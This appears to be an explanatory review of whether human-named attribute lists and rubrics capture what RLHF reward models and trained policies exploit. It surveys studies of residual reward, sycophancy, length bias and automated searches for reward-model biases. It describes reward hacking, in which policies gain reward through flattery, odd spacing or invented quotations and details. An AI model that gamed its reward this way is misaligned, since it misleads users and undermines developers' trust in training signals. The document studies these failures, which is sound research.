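# Whether human-named attribute lists cover what reinforcement-learned policies actually exploit

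## How a reward is built from named attributes, and what is in dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a language model to give answers that people prefer. First, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Next, developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it can score any new response. Finally, a training algorithm adjusts the probabilities that the language model assigns to possible responses to each prompt, making responses that score well more likely. Researchers call the language model in this last stage the policy.

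Developers often describe the reward as a list of attributes that people have named, such as helpfulness, correctness and safety. The list may explain an existing reward or define the reward itself, with a score for each attribute and a rule for adding up the scores. The dispute is over whether such a list accounts for what the trained policy learned to exploit, or whether the policy relies heavily on features that nobody named.

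### From comparisons to a trained policy

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the chance that people pick one response over another depends only on the gap between the two scores. Training minimises a loss that He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, write in one line:

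loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here y⁺ is the response people preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula predicts an even split when the two responses have equal scores, and predicts that people will choose the higher-scored response about 88% of the time when the gap is 2.

The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt, so the zero point is arbitrary. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that one can add any function of the prompt to the reward without changing the loss, so a 4 on one prompt need not be better than a 2 on another. The loss also doesn't include annotators' reasons for their choices. If they keep picking the better-argued answer and that answer is also longer, a model that tracks length lowers the loss too. This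 is why a reward model can predict people's choices accurately without giving any insight into why they made them, as Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) observe in *What's In My Human Feedback?*.

The policy then trains against the score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, give the standard form:

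r(x, y) − β · ( log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) )

π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the price of moving away. A response that the policy now produces far more readily than the starting model did has to earn its higher probability with a higher score. The penalty depends on distance alone. Drift toward accuracy costs as much as an equal drift toward flattery.

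### The forms a named list takes

The most literal way to build a reward from named attributes is to train a reward model with one output per attribute. For HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, Wang and colleagues had about 1,000 annotators rate responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three annotators rated each response. Their reward model predicts all five ratings. To train a policy, they combined the predicted ratings into one number, 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, with no weight on complexity or verbosity. They chose this sum because it best separated good from bad responses on a public test set.

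Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the model replies, "Great question! Ten minutes, then straight into cold water." If the reply is rated 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 4 for coherence, the reward is the sum of the weighted ratings, 1.95 + 3.20 + 1.80 = 6.95, so readers can see how much each attribute contributed.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 named scores. A small network uses the prompt to set their weights, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for algebra. The scores are linear readouts from the frozen internals of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, so they draw on features that comparison training had already shaped. Most of them also correlated positively with verbosity, so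 the developers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each until the correlation disappeared on a reference dataset. Some of that correlation was probably legitimate, since fuller answers are often more helpful, but it shows that a score's name does not establish what it measures.

Both systems are now old, and much recent work writes the list as a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check independently and reproducibly, and traces how rubrics spread from evaluation into training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), each prompt has its own weighted criteria, and a language model judge marks each one yes or no. The reward is the total weight of the desirable criteria the response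 meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the weight of all the criteria, so it falls between 0 and 1.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. They weighted the criteria by importance: 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. "Comprehensive coverage" was one of their explicit design aims. A generic list used for every prompt did worse, which they attributed to criteria that missed what particular prompts required. Their strongest variant gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. That variant is a hybrid, because the judge sees the list but can also base its rating on other things.

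Other researchers fit the list afterwards, to explain preferences or a reward that already exist. Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress a preference dataset into a short set of written principles. Obj-Disco, the method of Chen and colleagues, works from a reward and a series of saved copies of the policy, taken as training went on:

1. It finds the prompts where the current list explains the reward worst.
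2. A language model looks at how responses to those prompts changed over training and proposes descriptions of the change.
3. The method picks the description that most reduces the unexplained reward, and keeps it if judges can score it consistently and it follows a predictable trend.
4. The search repeats until the list reaches a set length.

Chen and colleagues argue that lists drawn up in advance risk omitting "unknown unknowns". They tested this on a reward model meant to promote helpfulness. Obj-Disco, which searches without a fixed list, found a misaligned objective, such as growing permissiveness about illegal acts, in 58.8% of 34 runs. A version restricted to three objectives fixed beforehand found one in 23.5% of runs, and a version with fifteen did so in 44.1%. The difference between fifteen fixed objectives and the open search is too small to establish clearly with 34 runs, so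 a longer list may provide much of the open search's benefit.

### Why developers like lists

There is a strong practical case for naming attributes, because it lets developers inspect and adjust a reward in ways that a single opaque score does not. Wang and colleagues, the ArmoRM team, give the example of a score that is 40% helpfulness and 60% length. A developer who can see that split can spot the bias and reweight the score. *QA-LIGN* (2025) describes a reward made of written principles that lets developers see which principle a response violated, and add, drop or rebalance principles without retraining a reward model.

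Training with attribute lists also seems to produce better policies in some settings. On a medical benchmark, Gunjal and colleagues' rubric-trained policy scored up to a relative 31% higher than one trained on 1-to-10 ratings from a judge without a rubric. With a rubric, judges of every size also matched human preferences more closely, and small judges improved the most.

Some researchers treat attribute lists as a cure for reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward while the quality the reward should measure stagnates or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes much hacking to compressing a complex target into a signal that cannot represent it. If so, several named scores or an explicit rubric should help, because they compress the target less. Sceptics doubt that this reduces compression enough to prevent hacking.

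### Named part and residual

The doubt is easier to state with the reward split in two:

reward(x, y) = C( a₁(x, y), …, a_k(x, y) ) + e(x, y)

The a's are the response's scores on the k named attributes, and C is the rule that combines them, such as a weighted sum. The residual, e, is the part of the reward that the named attributes do not predict.

In the egg example, an ordinary reward model, trained on comparisons and put on the same scale, might give the reply 7.40. The named part is still 6.95, so the residual is 0.45. If deleting "Great question!" lowers the score to 7.00 but leaves the ratings on the three named attributes unchanged, the greeting was worth 0.40, all of it in the residual. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size predicts that people would pick the version with the greeting about 60% of the time.

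The size of a residual depends on which responses one averages over. Chen and colleagues take its root mean square over responses from successive stages of training. A list fitted only to the starting model's responses could fit those very well but fit later ones worse, because training changes which responses the model produces.

A rubric reward is the weighted sum of the judge's verdicts, so measured against those verdicts the residual is zero by construction. The reward can still fail if the judge credits an item that a careful reader would refuse. It can also fail when every verdict is right but people care about something that no criterion mentions; the residual is then in their preferences rather than in the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues measure these problems separately. They check the training judge against a panel of stronger judges on the same criteria, and they compare rubric-based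 verdicts with rubric-free judging, in which judges assess overall quality without seeing the criteria. The two problems need different repairs, because adding criteria does not correct a judge that misreads the existing ones.

### The argument in steps

The sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. People choose the attribute list, and they choose from what they can put into words.
2. The reward also responds to properties of responses that are not on the list.
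3. Policy training strengthens whatever raises the reward, whether or not it has a name.
4. So scores on the named attributes can give a readable but misleading account of what the policy learned.

Attribute lists fitted afterwards still depend on premise 1, though less strongly. A search like Obj-Disco's can find attributes that no developer thought of, but it discards any that judges cannot score consistently from a description. The list therefore excludes anything the reward tracks that cannot be described in a short phrase.

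There is direct evidence for premise 2. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) found that a leading open reward model often scores responses higher for redundant spacing and invented content, which attribute lists are unlikely to include. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports biases in five reward models, including one toward the style of particular language models. However, whether a bias is unlisted depends on the list. For example, length is a well-known bias, but HelpSteer2 lists it as an attribute.

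Premise 3 follows from the training objective, although the drift penalty limits the effect. The weakest part of the argument is the step from the premises to the conclusion. An unnamed property might raise the score a little but never matter, because the policy seldom produces it or because the penalty for producing it outweighs the gain. Or the policy might be able to produce it on every prompt with little penalty, in which case even a small bonus would be enough to make it matter. The dispute is about which case is typical, and the premises don't settle it.

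Three alternatives to the unnamed-features explanation could also make the conclusion true, independently of premise 2. A policy may exploit a judge's errors in scoring listed attributes. The rule for adding up scores may favour responses that satisfy many minor items. Or a trait, meaning a stable tendency across many prompts, may spread from other things the policy learned without ever being rewarded itself.

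Readable explanations of rewards have a patchy record when tested by intervention. He et al. trained a model to explain why one response outscored another, then edited the responses to check the explanations. Adding the supposed cause to the weaker response should raise its score, and removing it from the stronger one should lower it. Even after training on this feedback, only 38% to 48% of the explanations passed in both directions, depending on the models. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) reports a loosely similar result for the internal parts of reward models. Breaking the score down into 64 internal components did not predict which ones mattered when Nadaf swapped them out, either in ArmoRM or in a single-score model. The test used one pair of responses per attribute and examined network parts rather than readable explanations, so it is an analogy at best.

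### What "cover" can mean

People who say that a list covers a reward may have any of three claims in mind.

One claim is that a list of attributes can be used to predict which of two responses people will pick. Movva and colleagues tested this kind of claim with features they extracted from preference data and named afterwards. They found that a few features account for most of the signal that a reward model can use.

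**Predicting the reward's score.** The named part tracks the number that the reward model returns, so the residual is small on average.

**Explaining what changed in the policy.** The list identifies how the trained policy differs from its starting point, and rewarding the listed attributes produced those differences.

Testing whether a list accounts for what a policy exploits requires looking at how the policy changed. Lists are often judged instead by how well they predict choices or scores, which is not enough. Movva and colleagues note that a dataset can measure a preference only on features that differ between the paired responses. If both responses in every pair are equally flattering, flattery predicts no choices, and a list can omit it without losing accuracy. The reward model still returns some score for a more flattering response, and the policy can produce one. Predicting scores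 is closer to what happens in training, but an average over many responses can hide a small, steady bonus like the one the egg reply earned.

Chen and colleagues tested the policy more directly. They trained a new policy on the list that Obj-Disco had recovered and measured how much of the original reward it earned. In every setting it earned more than 90% of what the originally trained policy did. But two policies can earn similar rewards while behaving differently, and a ratio of average scores depends on where zero lies, which Bradley-Terry training leaves arbitrary. They also showed people a response from the original policy and asked which of four other models had produced the most similar one. Participants chose the policy trained on the recovered list 35.6% of the time and the model with no such training 20.6% of the time, where chance is 25%. The list therefore captured some of the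 policy's behaviour, but far less than one would infer from the 90% figure alone.

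## How much of people's preferences named attributes explain

Most of the evidence on attribute lists concerns how well they predict people's choices. Researchers score responses on a set of attributes, fit a regression to predict which response people picked or how highly they rated it, and report how well it fits. The results vary widely. On one commonly used dataset, one team's named features predicted nearly as well as a reward model, while another team's features got less than a third of the way to the reward model's performance. Much of this variation comes from how researchers measure the attributes and what they compare the predictions with.

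### Measures and the noise ceiling

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the prediction matches the choice. Guessing gives 50%. The area under the curve, or AUC, also accounts for how confident the predictions are. It is the probability that the predictor gave response A better odds in a random pair where people chose A than in a random pair where they chose B. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

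For ratings, researchers usually report R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average rating)

An R² of 0 means the predictions do no better than always guessing the average, and an R² of 1 means they are exact.

No predictor can score perfectly on these measures when predicting human choices, because people disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers. Suppose that 70% of people would pick the better response in every pair, and that the dataset records one person's choice per pair. A predictor that always identifies the majority preference will still be right only 70% of the time, and its AUC will be 0.70. If the choices are coded as 0s and 1s, its R² will be just 0.16. An attribute list with an AUC of 0.65 on this dataset achieves three-quarters of the maximum possible gain over chance. So a low R² or a middling AUC is weak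 evidence that a list has left something out.

Real ceilings are probably low. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that language model judges were more self-consistent than human experts on a matched design, and far more so than crowd workers. But measuring the ceiling for a given dataset would take many judgements of every pair, which few datasets have. Researchers usually compare the list with a trained reward model instead:

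explained share = (AUC of the list − 0.5) / (AUC of the reward model − 0.5)

The reward model may itself fall well short of the ceiling. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons. Using the text alone, all ten stayed below an AUC of 0.74. They then added four inputs: the response's length, a toxicity score, signs of a refusal, and the similarity between prompt and response. The best model reached 0.84. All four inputs derive from text the models could already read, so the text-only versions had left a lot of signal unused. Such a large gain from four simple inputs is surprising and worth replicating. If the result replicates, a list with an AUC of 0.67 would explain 71% of the gain over chance (0.5) achieved by a reward model at 0.74, but only 50% of the gain achieved by one at 0.84.

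### Lists fixed in advance

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran an early regression of this kind. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more polite or more truthful. A regression on those labels predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. The regression's accuracy gain over chance was therefore about 97% of the reward model's. However, with 1,000 test comparisons, the margin of error on the 71.3% is nearly three points either way.

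This is the best result that attribute lists have, but it is less impressive than it looks because many of the 23 features are close to synonyms for "better", such as more informative, more relevant, more logically sound and better written. When GPT-4 decides which of two responses is more rigorous, its overall opinion of them probably influences the answer. To that extent, the regression measures how often GPT-4 agrees with the annotators, and the specific attributes contribute little to the result.

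A single named attribute can also cover different behaviours. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, which they took as evidence that preference data encourages sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate. An attribute called "agrees with the user" doesn't separate warranted agreement, which a developer would want to reward, from flattery, which they would want to penalise.

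Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, built a reward from a fixed list of 13 features, including factuality, readability and "too long", plus response length. A language model scored each response on the features, and a logistic regression set their weights. They then used each reward to pick the best of 16 responses and asked another model, Claude 2, whether it preferred that response to a random one from the same batch. On HH-RLHF, the feature-based reward won 74% of these comparisons, while a conventional reward model built on the same small language model won 59%. With GPT-3.5 scoring the features, the feature-based reward won 81%. On a second dataset of forum answers, the two rewards built on the small model were too close to tell apart, at 58% and 56%.

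*Dataset Featurization* (2025) repeated the exercise with features found by an automatic search. These performed about as well as the same number of hand-picked features, and better when the search could supply more. So people's intuitions about what matters were fairly good, but they listed too few features.

This doesn't establish that the named attributes were people's reasons for their preferences. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that, in five public sets of labels, features that don't measure the quality the labels were meant to record still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. Some of an attribute list's accuracy can likewise come from cues such as formatting, if its attributes correlate with them.

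### Features found first and named afterwards

Movva and colleagues derived features from the data first and named them afterwards. They converted each response to an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises its content, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's in each pair. They then trained a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. To name each feature, a language model read five pairs in which the feature was strong and wrote a short description of the difference, such as "uses emojis". A second model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discarded any feature whose values didn't track its description.

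They did this for seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. On average, the sparse features predicted people's choices with an AUC of 0.672, and a reward model fine-tuned on the same data reached 0.766. Movva and colleagues report that the sparse features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over chance, averaging the shares for the individual datasets. (Dividing one average gain by the other gives 65%.) The sparse features achieved 84% of the gain over chance of a regression on the full embeddings.

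The averages hide a wide spread. They match the five datasets below, for which Movva and colleagues plot separate results.

| Dataset | Sparse features (AUC) | Full embeddings (AUC) | Reward model (AUC) | Features' share of the reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes between chatbots) | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM (crowd workers in many countries) | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
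| Community Alignment (responses with varied values) | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (upvoted comments) | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

Most of the missing third is lost at the embedding stage, before naming begins, so it shouldn't be read as features that nobody can name. The full embeddings achieve only 77% of the reward model's gain, and reducing them to 32 features loses another 10 points. Allowing 128 features did not improve prediction. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of the gap reflects information that embeddings of responses alone miss, such as whether an answer is correct for its prompt, and correctness is on nearly every developer's list. On HH-RLHF, where the gap is widest, letting the embedding regression account for how the prompt and response interact raised its AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

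The same point helps explain why Sharma and colleagues' features recovered almost everything on HH-RLHF while the sparse autoencoder's features recovered 30%. GPT-4 labelled each pair using the prompt and both responses, whereas the sparse autoencoder used response embeddings without the prompt. The comparison is rough because the two figures use different measures and different subsets of the data.

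The 67% may also err in the other direction, by overstating how much the written descriptions explain. The regression used the network's own values for each feature, and the descriptions track those values only loosely. In an average dataset, 19.6 of the 32 features got a description that tracked them reliably, and the mean correlation between description and feature was 0.33. A correlation of that size means the description accounts for roughly a tenth of the feature's variation. If a judge scored responses using the descriptions, the scores would measure the features much less accurately and would probably predict choices less well.

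The descriptions do reflect some of the reasons people give for their preferences, though. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained in writing why they chose a response. Of 5,000 such explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

Movva and colleagues also separate the features that vary within a dataset's pairs from the features that annotators reward. How the responses are generated largely determines which features vary. PRISM drew its responses from 21 different language models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a sensitive subject. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers reflecting diverse values, and the resulting pairs differ more in substance, such as whether a travel plan is luxurious or cheap. A reward model can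 therefore learn quite different things from the two datasets, even though their annotators had the same instructions.

Annotators' preferences also vary between datasets and sometimes contradict each other. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on LMArena, while going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. An attribute called "refuses" would need opposite weights in the two datasets, and developers often mix such datasets.

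The oddest result in Community Alignment is that responses emphasising sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. The response pairs suggest that annotators disliked it because it was irrelevant. People had asked for outfit ideas or help with a website, and one of the answers lectured them about their carbon footprint. Hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. The attribute's name describes the feature accurately but is misleading about why it was penalised. A reward model could apply the same penalty to prompts that are about sustainability.

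A developer would be unlikely to put "mentions sustainability" on a list before seeing the data. Methods that derive attributes from the data also differ in what they find. On each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from their own method with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. When they controlled for length, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles covered LMArena voters' preference for headings and bullet points, or for unsafe answers. When both sets were included in the same regression, 34 features and 21 principles still helped predict choices, so each method found attributes that the other missed.

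### What people say they value and what they rate highly

Unlike most preference datasets, PRISM includes a survey of what participants wanted. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares these stated priorities with participants' ratings. The 1,396 participants first rated the importance of seven attributes: factuality, helpfulness, safety, fluency, creativity, diversity of viewpoints, and fit with their own values. They then scored 29,347 responses from 1 to 100. Up to four language models answered each opening prompt, so the researchers could compare responses within a conversation to control for differences between people and between prompts.

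They measured 12 features of each response with simple rules. Seven were proxies for the surveyed attributes. For example, they counted numbers and capitalised words for factuality, and cautionary phrases for safety. The other five were not in the survey: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases of praise, and refusal language.

Predicting preferences from only which model wrote a response and where it appeared on the screen gave an R² of 0.195. Adding the seven proxies raised it to 0.226, adding the five unsurveyed features instead raised it to 0.231, and adding both raised it to 0.256. The twelve text features together therefore added 0.061, and the proxies alone added 0.031, about half as much. The two groups overlap little, since their separate contributions sum to 0.067, only slightly more than their joint contribution.

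Length was the strongest feature. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt. Refusal language was associated with 2.14 fewer points. In later turns, where participants chose between two answers from the same model, the effect of length fell to 1.84 points.

The measurements suggest but don't establish that what people reward depends at least as much on things they were never asked about as on things they said they cared for, because most of the proxies were poor. Participants also rated their chosen response on the seven attributes after each conversation, and only the proxies for fluency and viewpoint diversity clearly tracked those ratings. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to perceived factuality, and the count of cautionary phrases had none to perceived safety. The increase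 from 0.195 to 0.226 therefore reflects only how much some crude word counts can explain. Proper fact-checking of each response might have explained much more.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu's follow-up supports this. They replaced the word counts with other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response. With this measure, people who said they cared more about an attribute gave relatively higher scores to models that others saw as strong on it. The average effect was 0.85 rating points, compared with 0.00 for the text proxies in the same regression. Model identity, which accounts for most of the R², presumably captures much of the named attributes, along with everything else typical of a model.

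Participants in the study perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, and length was the feature most closely tied to that perception among the 12 studied. The association is small, at 0.09 standard deviations, and some of it is justified because a longer answer has room for more information. Even so, human ratings of "factual" will partly reflect length. ArmoRM had the same problem, since most of its named scores rose with verbosity. The residual is therefore an unreliable guide to what the list misses. When an unnamed feature influences the named scores, the residual shrinks and the list seems to explain more, but the feature still affects the reward under another attribute's name.

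People can easily describe their preferences about length. In free-text feedback, at least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. Those requests also predicted how much weight a person gave length in other conversations, while the relative priorities from the survey did not. The survey didn't include length, but adding it would be much easier than accounting for a feature that nobody can describe. However, the study is correlational, and its responses came from late-2023 models and had a median length of 57 words, so the importance of length may not carry over to current systems.

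### Whether judges follow their own criteria

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, use the term schematic adherence for how well a language model judge's overall verdict follows from its own scores on individual criteria. They asked four judges to compare responses to 500 difficult user queries on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and to give an overall verdict in the same pass. They then predicted the verdict from the judge's five scores, first with a weighted sum and then with a more flexible formula that includes squares and products. Adherence is the higher of the two R² values.

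In GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, 26% of the variation was unexplained, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open model, it was 71% when the model reasoned before answering and close to 90% when it didn't. Scores on different criteria were also nearly interchangeable, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had found something similar in 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o, where correctness, completeness and style all loaded heavily on one underlying factor. A judge that scores style and correctness nearly the same isn't really applying them as separate criteria.

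*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats all of the unexplained part as implicit bias, which goes too far because not all of it reflects a hidden criterion. Randomness in the verdicts also adds to it, and so do failed outputs, because Feuer and colleagues recorded a verdict they couldn't extract as "no preference". They also found that the unexplained part almost vanished once they turned individual verdicts into a ranking of models. They interpreted this as the ranking hiding real uncertainty, but we would also expect it if much of the unexplained part were random error, which averages out over many verdicts.

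The judges in that experiment are obsolete, and newer ones seem better. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models and found them broadly trustworthy in aggregate. But more detailed instructions made the judges less lenient by 28.9 percentage points on one task, and switching judge models changed leniency by as much as 56.1 points. The tasks were simpler than Feuer and colleagues' (rating sentiment and toxicity, or marking answers right or wrong), so we can't tell from these results how closely a current judge's overall verdict follows a list of criteria.

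Low adherence affects training only when the judge gives a single overall rating, as in the strongest variant of Gunjal and colleagues' method. If code adds up the judge's verdicts on separate criteria, the judge gives no overall verdict, although near-identical criterion scores can still do harm.

### What an explained share leaves open

Movva and colleagues' 67% measures how much of human preference one can recover after studying the data, with features fitted separately to each dataset. People sometimes cite it to show that a short list covers most of what people prefer, but a developer who writes a list before training can't study the data first. A fair test would freeze a list, score it on comparisons its writers had never seen, and use attributes specific enough that the judge couldn't rate them from a general impression. Sharma and colleagues' regression roughly meets the first two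 conditions but fails the third.

Rare features also have little effect on averages over pairs. Suppose a verbal mannerism appears in one of the two responses in 1% of pairs and raises that response's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Leaving it off the list lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is far too small to detect with 1,000 comparisons. But under a Bradley-Terry model, the mannerism adds 0.85 to the reward, about twice as much as the greeting in the egg example.

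Every dataset here contains text from people or models that had not yet trained against the reward in question. A mannerism they rarely used counts for little in the explained share, even though a policy in training could use it in every answer.

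## What reward models respond to beyond the named attributes

Regressions on existing comparisons reveal little about rare features, so some researchers edit responses instead. They add one feature to a response, change as little else as possible, and score both versions. These tests have found preferences that few developers would think to list. Some of these could really be preferences for listed attributes, though, and researchers can't always distinguish the two with these tests.

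### Measuring a preference with paired responses

The egg reply with and without "Great question!" was a pair of this kind. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang and colleagues use such pairs to compute two quantities for a feature A:

mean reward difference = average of [ r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A) ]

judge win rate = share of pairs in which a judge picks the version with A, with a tie counting as half

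The paper calls feature A a bias if the mean reward difference is above 0 and the judge win rate is below 50%, meaning that the feature raises the reward but makes the response worse in the judge's view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as the judge in place of people.

Both quantities depend on the prompts. Wang and colleagues studied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that led the standard RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. Formatting a response as a list changed its score by an average of 0.02 on a broad mix of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

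The editing is also imperfect, because the language model that rewrites each response may change more than the target feature. *RATE*, a 2025 method for estimating the causal effect of an attribute on a reward, is also designed to address this problem. Wang and colleagues compared results from three companies' rewriters. One candidate feature, the use of long, multi-sentence bullets in ideas for TikTok videos, added 6.37 points with one rewriter but 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two. A study that used only the first rewriter could have reported this feature as the largest bias of all.

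### Searching for biases automatically

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests for medical advice. They had language models generate prompts for each topic and ran the following search on each topic separately.

1. **Propose.** Six open language models answer the prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model looks for features that separate high scores from low ones. It sees the scores in reverse, so it looks for faults in what are really the best-scoring answers.
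2. **Test.** A rewriter adds each proposed feature to a sample of responses, which gives a mean reward difference and a judge win rate.
3. **Select.** The search drops the features that do worst on either measure. From the rest, it keeps those with the best combinations of a high reward difference and a low win rate.
4. **Mutate.** A language model writes four variations on each surviving feature, and these go back to the testing step.
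5. **Validate.** After several rounds, the survivors face new prompts and all three rewriters. The researchers then remove duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind.

This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Wang and colleagues then tested all 17 on held-out prompts, and ten met the requirement of a significant result on both measures with at least two of the three rewriters. The ranges below cover the three rewriters, and the last column gives the share of the original sampled responses that already had the feature.

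| Topic | Feature | Reward difference | Judge win rate | Already present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official or agency without a citation | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% | 1.6% |
| The model's consciousness | Explains terms in brief parentheses | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26–39% | 5.5% |
| The model's consciousness | Claims to learn continuously | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% | 10.2% |
| Political opinions | Opens by claiming to be objective and unbiased | +1.16 to +1.33 | 36–41% | 0.4% |
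| Political opinions | Puts triple spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% | 0.0% |
| Conspiracy theories | Affirms that vigilance is responsible scepticism | +0.24 to +1.05 | 9–36% | 33.1% |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional in case of distress | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% | 6.0% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encourages gathering evidence | −0.17 to +2.08 | 11–55% | 16.5% |
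| Unethical behaviour | Adds a checklist for reporting the behaviour | +0.58 to +2.07 | 12–33% | 0.0% |
| Unethical behaviour | Describes mistakes that get people caught | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57% | 5.5% |

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that, with a gap of 1.2, people would choose the version with the feature about 77% of the time, but the judge almost never chose the version with triple spaces.

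A typical attribute list might already cover some of the ten features. For example, a safety criterion might well ask for a suggestion to seek support. Length and helpfulness could also explain part of the bonus for features that add a sentence, because many of the original responses were bare refusals. In one published pair, a user wanted confirmation that aircraft trails are a plot to control the population. The original response was "I can't help with that," and the rewrite added a sentence about seeing a mental health professional. The rewriters had instructions to keep the length about the same, but one extra sentence makes a five-word refusal several times longer, and some readers would find it more helpful.

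### Triple spaces and invented details

Neither length in words nor helpfulness explains the preference for triple spaces, and the search found it largely by luck. One of the sampled answers about politics happened to contain a typo, and the proposing model suggested "minor spelling or typographical errors" as a feature. Adding such errors lowered the reward by 0.40, and a variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. A search for high rewards alone would have dropped both features, but the judge picked the edited versions in at most 6% of pairs, which is presumably why the search kept trying variations. The next one, extra spacing between words, raised the reward by 0.91, with a judge win rate of 22%. Triple spacing raised it by 0.41 on the small batch used at that stage, with a win rate of 3%, and by at least 1.00 in the final test.

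Wang and colleagues then measured the effect of triple spacing on the reward for all 20 topics. It clearly raised the reward on 11, by as much as 2.37 for conspiracy theories, and clearly lowered it on 7, by as much as 3.68 for workplace emails. Averaged over the 20 topics, the difference is about 0.07. An auditor who pooled all the prompts would probably have concluded that spacing did not affect the reward.

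In one pair showing the preference for unsourced quotations, a user asked whether a newspaper had published a correction. The original answer said the model couldn't provide information about specific articles, and the rewrite added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief. Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model favored invention more broadly, so they wrote a feature by hand that called for specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. It raised the reward by 2.52 ± 0.51, though the judge preferred the invented version in only 15.6% of pairs. Nearly every attribute list includes correctness, but on these prompts a policy could raise its reward by being less correct.

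The preference for fake quotations was thus a special case of a more general preference for invented content. A description that the search returns may be accurate but too narrow, so if a developer penalised only fake quotations, the reward model would still reward other inventions.

### What the search can miss

To test how often the search overlooks a real bias, Wang and colleagues planted three: an affirmative opening such as "Sure", section headers, and bulleted or numbered lists. They added a fixed bonus to the reward whenever the feature was present, along with random noise to represent everything else that affects a score. The proposal step often suggested the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Its success depended heavily on how common the feature was in the sampled responses, and was highest when a substantial share had it and a substantial share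 lacked it.

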